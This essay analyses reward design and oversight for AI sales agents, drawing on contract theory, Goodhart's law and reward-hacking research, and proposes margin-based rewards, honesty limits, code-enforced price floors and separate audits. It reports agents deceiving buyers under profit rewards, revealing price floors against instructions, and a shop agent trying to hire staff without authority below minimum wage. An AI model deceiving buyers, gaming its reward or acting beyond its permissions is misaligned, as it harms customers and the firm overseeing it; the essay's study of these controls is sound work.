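Two experiments indicate how much disposition can affect a negotiation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable language-model agents in a refund negotiation had conceded more than 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports that angry buyers rarely reached a deal and happy ones reached the most, although their economic limits were the same. Both studies varied disposition deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces a seller that gives in.

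Suppose an agent in the small market behaves as though each lost sale cost it 10 on top of the lost margin. It then charges 60 instead of 65. A firm has to compensate a person for the unpleasantness of every refusal, but it can correct an agent once. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward as a contract that the principal designs with the model's response in mind. Here, giving the agent a cost of 40 instead of 30 would bring the price back to 65. But the firm has to measure the tendency well. If the next version of the model lacks this tendency, the same correction will raise the price to 70.

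### What the firm can see

The main reason to delegate pricing is that the salesperson learns things headquarters doesn't know. A text-based seller agent learns about the buyer from messages, all of which the firm can keep. In Lal's model, delegation has no advantage when both sides have the same information. A second program could read the conversation and set the price while the agent writes the messages, much as a formula calculates the offers in Nguyen and colleagues' freight system. In theory, delegation is also favoured when the salesperson can send headquarters only a limited message, such as "high" or "low". That limit matters less for an agent, because it can pass on the whole conversation.

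An agent may also be better at understanding a buyer than at using that understanding to get a better deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested agents negotiating deals with several terms. Agents that were told what the other side valued described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better results. Opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient. If the same is true of bargaining over price alone, a firm should have the agent question the buyer and a separate pricing program set the price based on the answers.

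The firm still has incomplete information. A transcript contains clues about what the buyer would pay, but not the exact figure. Nobody will read 10,000 conversations, and a model that reads them for the firm may misjudge buyers in the same way as the agent. A firm that rents its agent from another company also needs a contract that gives it the records. The case for central pricing is stronger for an AI agent than for a salesperson who visits factories, but it depends on the firm having a good pricing program, which the online car lender that charged too much lacked.

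Close supervision can discourage a salesperson from gathering information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Aghion and Tirole in which an agent has less reason to learn about a problem if a well-informed principal is likely to overrule her. An AI agent with no reason to avoid effort shouldn't have this problem. If its training reward depends on the final margin, asking the buyer a useful question raises that reward even when another program sets the price.

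### Margin figures that nobody has to trust

Equipment makers told Lo and colleagues that they pay salespeople based on revenue because the salespeople would never believe the firm's margin figures. This objection doesn't apply to an AI agent, because it isn't paid. The cost of a customised machine is still hard to calculate, but the firm can wait until it knows the cost before scoring the sale for training.

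Even a rough cost figure is much better than none. If the firm in the small market believes its product costs 40 when it really costs 30, a margin reward leads the agent to charge 70, which lowers expected profit by 0.42 per buyer. A revenue reward, which is equivalent to assuming a cost of zero, lowers it by 3.75. The loss grows with the square of the error, so including a large cost matters more than estimating it precisely.

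### One policy in every sale

Suppose 100 salespeople each sell 20 packaging machines a year, and each has a 5% chance of a habit that wastes $2,000 per sale. The firm expects to lose $200,000 a year and will almost never lose more than $500,000. If one agent with the same 5% chance of such a habit replaces them all, the expected loss is unchanged, but the firm now has a 5% chance of losing $4 million a year.

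Liang and Xu note that automated negotiation lets both gains and systematic errors scale across transactions. Anthropic adds that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, so buying from two vendors may not spread the risk much. Buyers can also share what works. A message that gets a discount from one copy of an agent will probably get it from the others, whereas a sob story that persuades one salesperson may not persuade her colleagues.

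The same uniformity makes faults easier to find and repair. Reviewing a few hundred conversations can reveal a fault that affects every sale, and one change removes it everywhere. This is a reason for a firm to spend more on testing an agent before deployment than on assessing any one salesperson.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't foresee every situation, and describing each one takes time. Just as a contract can't depend on something a court can't verify, a reward can't include something current training methods can't teach. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. A wrong reward is therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and the useful task is to find the best incomplete reward.

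"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. If there is a vase in her path, the worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she could be charged for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward per box has no reason to avoid the vase. By the same reasoning, a salesperson on a margin commission knows without being told that she shouldn't invent a rival bidder. Training an agent for profit gives it no reason to avoid such lies, and in tests it made sellers less honest.

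Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite an example from Baker and colleagues in which a garage pays mechanics for completed repairs, and the mechanics mislead customers about which repairs they need. A firm may do better to leave an easily measured result out of the reward if it can't also reward honest advice. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest giving an AI system information about the wider returns to its work. For a program that labels photographs on a social network, these might include advertising revenue and bad publicity. A firm can reconcile the two suggestions by basing its sales agent's reward on amounts the firm gains or loses, such as refunds, and leaving out measures that only tend to accompany good selling, such as the close rate.

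### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states the problem in terms of rankings, calling a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from how the designer would. Multiplying every margin by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does no harm. Replacing margin with revenue is harmful because, for an agent that has to guess, revenue ranks a price of 50 above one of 65.

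*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four forms of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished, and each has a counterpart in selling:

| Form | How it could arise in selling |
|---|---|
| Regressional | A firm tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with last month's highest margin, which was partly luck |
| Extremal | Higher prices mean higher profit until the agent pushes buyers past their limits and they return the goods |
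| Causal | Good products sell easily, so close rate and profit rise together, but discounting raises only the close rate |
| Adversarial | Buyers learn that the threat of a bad rating gets them a discount |

### What happens to omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. Improving one feature eventually requires giving up some of another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every feature the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

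That may not matter if the lowest value is tolerable. The main theorem therefore also requires that pushing the features far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low. Under these conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

A small example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that pressing a customer for an extra *m* on a sale costs the firm m²/20 in later orders. Pressing for 10 brings a net gain of 5, pressing for 20 brings nothing, and pressing for 30 loses 15. An agent rewarded only for *m* keeps pressing for more. But if the customer's later orders were worth at most 5, pressing for 30 would still leave the firm 25 better off. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about legal liability, which can exceed the value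 of many sales, than about one-time buyers. A short trial can also mislead, because the agent helps the firm at first.

The price can't change without limit this way, because it stays between the floor and the list price, but what the agent tells buyers has no such bounds. The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimising a fixed reward, whereas an agent with frozen weights stops optimising when training ends. The danger returns if the firm keeps training the agent on the sales it makes.

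Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to prevent the robot from changing the features its reward omits, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. The second is to revise the reward regularly to cover whatever currently matters most, and to limit how far the robot can move between revisions. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot never gives up omitted features without gaining something in its reward in exchange. If it might destroy them for almost nothing, the only safe option is to switch it off immediately. When both remedies are used, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

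Work from 2026 extends the argument in two directions. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* derives an index of how far each quality is over- or under-rewarded. If λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, *r* the weight of a quality in the evaluation and *w* its value to the firm, the index is

λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

with *r* at zero for anything the evaluation omits. Suppose λ is 0.5. The firm values margin at 1, honesty at 1 and customer ratings at 0.2, while the evaluation gives margin 1, ratings 0.6 and honesty nothing. The indices are 1 for margin, 2 for ratings and 0.5 for honesty. If the agent divides its attention in proportion to the resulting weights, honesty gets 26% instead of 45%, and ratings get 21% instead of 9%.

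The paper also argues that tools make the problem worse because they interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, an agent with four tools needs 10 checks and one with eight needs 36. Anthropic's shop fits this pattern, since refunds and store credits increased when a supervisor cut the discounts. The proof shows that an incomplete evaluation always causes some loss, but not how much, and a firm could reasonably accept a small loss.

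*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward for outcomes is harmless with a weak agent and catastrophic with a sufficiently strong one, while the right limits on capability make the same reward useful. The theorem concerns systems far more powerful than AI sales agents, and so far weaker models have done worse as sellers, often by selling below cost. Still, the theorem suggests that a firm should reconsider the reward and the limits together whenever it installs a stronger model.

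### Rewards compared in the small market

When an agent can't tell buyers apart, its reward determines the price exactly. The outcomes below are for the small market, where cost is 30 and the most each buyer would pay is spread evenly from 40 to 100. The agent gets each reward only for a completed sale, and zero otherwise.

| Reward for a sale at price *p* | Price | Buyers who accept | Firm's profit per buyer |
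|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (close rate) | 40 | 100% | 10.00 |
| p (revenue) | 50 | 83% | 16.67 |
| p − 30 (margin) | 65 | 58% | 20.42 |
| Margin + 0.1 × (100 − p) | 61.1 | 65% | 20.16 |
| Margin + 0.3 × (100 − p) | 50 | 83% | 16.67 |
| Margin + 0.5 × (100 − p) | 40 | 100% | 10.00 |

The last three rows add a customer rating that improves with the discount. A firm might include one to encourage good service. At 0.3 per unit of discount, the rating term undoes the whole benefit of rewarding margin, because

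(p − 30) + 0.3 × (100 − p) = 0.7 × p

The cost cancels out, so the agent sets the same prices as it would under a revenue reward. At about 0.42 and above, it charges 40 and sells to everyone.

The rating works like a kickback. In Kräkel and Schöttner's model, a buyer gives the salesperson a share of the discount she grants. Here the buyer gives the agent a better rating, which costs the buyer nothing and which the firm's own formula converts into 0.3 of the discount. In one respect this is worse for the firm than a bribe, because a firm that tolerates kickbacks can pay its salespeople a lower commission, but an AI agent has no commission to reduce.

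An agent that knew the most each buyer would pay would still charge that amount, since 0.7 × p rises with the price. The rating leads to worse pricing when the agent has to guess the buyer's limit. Ratings can also contain useful complaints about rudeness or false promises, so a firm may not want to discard them. It could estimate how much of each rating the price explains and use only the rest, provided it has data on enough price differences that didn't depend on the buyer.

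These rewards have different kinds of errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who classify such errors as misweighting, ontological or scope errors. Rewarding revenue is a misweighting error because it gives cost no weight. Rewarding a star rating is an ontological error if the rating stands in for something different that the firm cares about, which is whether the customer was served well. Rewarding margin on the day of the sale is a scope error when customers can return goods or buy again, neither of which happens in the small market.

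### A reward in money

A firm that has refunds and repeat customers can widen the scope of the margin reward:

reward = price − cost − refunds and credits − expected loss of later margin

Suppose an agent sells the packaging machine for $47,000 by promising a delivery date that the factory can't meet. The firm credits the buyer $1,500, and the chance of a second order with a margin of $17,000 falls by 10 percentage points. The reward is the $17,000 margin on the sale, minus the $1,500 credit and the $1,700 expected loss on the second order, or $13,800. An honest sale at $45,000 would have scored $15,000.

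Refusing a sale should score zero and selling below cost should score less than zero, so that the score distinguishes a sensible refusal from a bad deal. Extra points for closing a sale, keeping conversations short or imitating past salespeople would each move the agent's price away from the best one.

The last term is the weak point because repeat orders arrive months later, if at all, and the firm has to forecast them from early signs. The forecast is another proxy, so an agent might learn to raise it by pleasing customers who send friendly messages, without making them any more likely to return. A cautious firm would start with average figures for a few plain events, such as a cancellation or a complaint it has confirmed, and check them against actual orders each year.

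The reward should contain no thresholds. Firms use quotas partly to motivate people. An agent doesn't need that motivation, but a threshold still makes the next sale worth more to it than the sale's margin. Targets can easily return, as they did in Project Vend. Anthropic reports that the supervising agent had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week, and announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether the shopkeeper cut prices to meet these targets.

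A firm may have a real deadline. If it must raise cash by Friday to pay its suppliers, it does gain from selling sooner. It can add the monetary value of being paid earlier to the reward for every sale before Friday, with no jump at the hundredth sale.

### Honesty and the law as limits

If the reward deducts $500 for a false claim that raises the price by $2,000, the agent will learn to make the claim. Honesty therefore works better as a limit. Any conversation in which the agent invents a rival bidder, misstates the stock or calls a price final when it isn't should get the lowest possible score, whatever the margin. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, margin is a consequentialist objective, based on outcomes, and the honesty rule is a deontological one, based on the actions themselves.

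In *EvoEmo* (2025), which had no such limit, the procedure repeatedly selected the negotiating agents with the highest payoffs, and sellers began to manipulate and deceive. The paper attributes this partly to a payoff that included little or no penalty for these tactics.

The limit is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. Two AI judges disagreed widely about how many sellers had lied outright, and a seller can mislead a buyer without saying anything false. If the judge wrongly flags honest statements, a severe penalty may also teach the agent to say as little as possible about the product. Simulated negotiations help because the firm can cheaply check every training conversation and have people review the doubtful ones.

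To keep an agent within the law, a list of permitted transactions is safer than a list of laws. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent responded to reports of theft by trying to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. A rule against breaking employment law would have required the agent to know the minimum wage. If its software had allowed only sales, refunds and orders from suppliers, it could not have hired anyone at any wage. Even with such a list, the firm still has to check whether prices differ between groups of customers, because no single conversation reveals this.

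### A floor outside the model

A program should compare each offer with the price floor before the buyer sees it. Hughes reports on a car dealer that rejected its chatbot's offer only after the customer had received it. Albayaydh and Zhao tested software that checks messages between agents before delivery. Over 30 trials per condition, it made outcomes less variable with both models, though agreement was already common without it.

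The floor also shouldn't appear in the prompt. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models acting as sellers often revealed the lowest price they could accept early in the negotiation, against their instructions. Human negotiators in the same exercise settled around $230,000, while two of the models tended towards the seller's minimum of $225,000. Stronger models may be less likely to reveal the floor, but leaving it out of the prompt means they don't have it to reveal. *Deal Me Maybe* found that simple emotional instructions affected whether models kept to their constraints, which is another reason to enforce them in ordinary code.

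A price floor insures the firm against a breakdown in an agent rewarded on margin. In theory, an agent that works properly doesn't need one, because the floor only blocks profitable sales to buyers whose limits the agent knows. Suppose the agent learns the limit of one buyer in five, and the firm sets a floor of 50. While the agent works properly, the floor costs the firm 0.50 per buyer in lost sales. If the agent breaks down and gives everyone the lowest price it can, the floor raises profit per buyer from 10 to 16.67. The floor therefore raises expected profit if the chance of such a breakdown is above about 7%. A firm that has tested its agent thoroughly can set a lower floor.

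### Escalation with evidence

Some buyers really can't pay the floor price, so the agent needs a way to ask for an exception. The request should include evidence someone can check, such as a rival's written quotation. Unlike the supervisor in Anthropic's shop, the person or program that decides should not share the agent's faults.

The firm can subtract the cost of a manager's time from the agent's reward for each request. This deduction discourages frivolous requests without the wasted hours of lobbying that serve the same purpose with a salesperson. If the deduction is too large, the agent will let good customers leave instead of asking.

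A firm might also treat frequent requests as a sign that the agent is behaving well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss whether an AI system's willingness to seek human input could indicate how closely its goals match its designer's. They warn that a system could exploit a simple count of requests by asking about cases where it has little to lose. The firm should therefore review a random sample of the deals that the agent didn't refer to anyone. Evidence of a rival's offer can also be faked, because a buyer with a language model can produce a convincing quotation in seconds. The manager may have to check the quotation against the rival's public prices or ask the buyer for an order number.

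### Testing whether discounts were needed

A firm can find out by experiment how often buyers who pay $45,000 would have paid $47,000. When the agent proposes to cut the price from $47,000 to $45,000, a program allows the cut in most cases but holds the price in a random few. In those few cases, the agent can truthfully tell the buyer that it has no authority to go lower.

If every buyer would accept $45,000, holding the price at $47,000 is worthwhile when more than 88% of them would accept that too, since 15,000/17,000 is 0.88. The choice of when to hold firm must be random, because if the agent made it, the results would make price look less important than it is, as the dealers' records did for car loans.

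The tests cost money. Suppose only 80% of buyers would accept the higher price. To distinguish that reliably from 88%, the firm would have to hold its price about 150 times, at an average loss of $1,400 each, or $210,000 in total. That is too much for most makers of packaging machines. A shop selling $47 items in the same proportions could run the test for about $210. Firms that make a few large sales will have to rely more on audits and on buyers' later orders.

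Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy requires something like price tests, although they don't discuss them. In their model, the person sees how the world has changed before choosing the next reward, but a firm doesn't automatically see the sales it could have made at other prices. Price tests supply some of that information. They also produce the price differences the firm needs to separate the effect of a discount on a customer's rating from everything else that affects it.

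### Audit measures kept out of the reward

The firm should keep some measures out of the reward and use them only to check the agent. These might include the share of deals at the price floor, the results of the price tests, and honesty ratings from a judge not used in training. If one of these enters the reward, the agent learns to improve it, and the firm can no longer use it to tell whether the underlying behaviour has improved.

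This advice seems to contradict Holmström's principle that any informative signal belongs in the contract, but the principle assumes that the signal still means the same thing once pay depends on it. The agent can't influence what rivals charge, so a rival's quotation satisfies this assumption fairly well. An honesty rating satisfies it badly because the agent writes the messages that the judge reads. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether people can have information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores. They have much more strategic systems in mind, but a separate audit is a simple version of the idea.

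Keeping a measure out of the reward doesn't protect it completely. If engineers train ten versions of the agent and deploy the one with the best audit results, they are still selecting for those results, though much more weakly than training would. The agent also can't learn from a measure left out of its reward, so when an audit finds a serious fault, the firm will probably have to change the reward to correct it, then find a new measure to check whether the correction worked.
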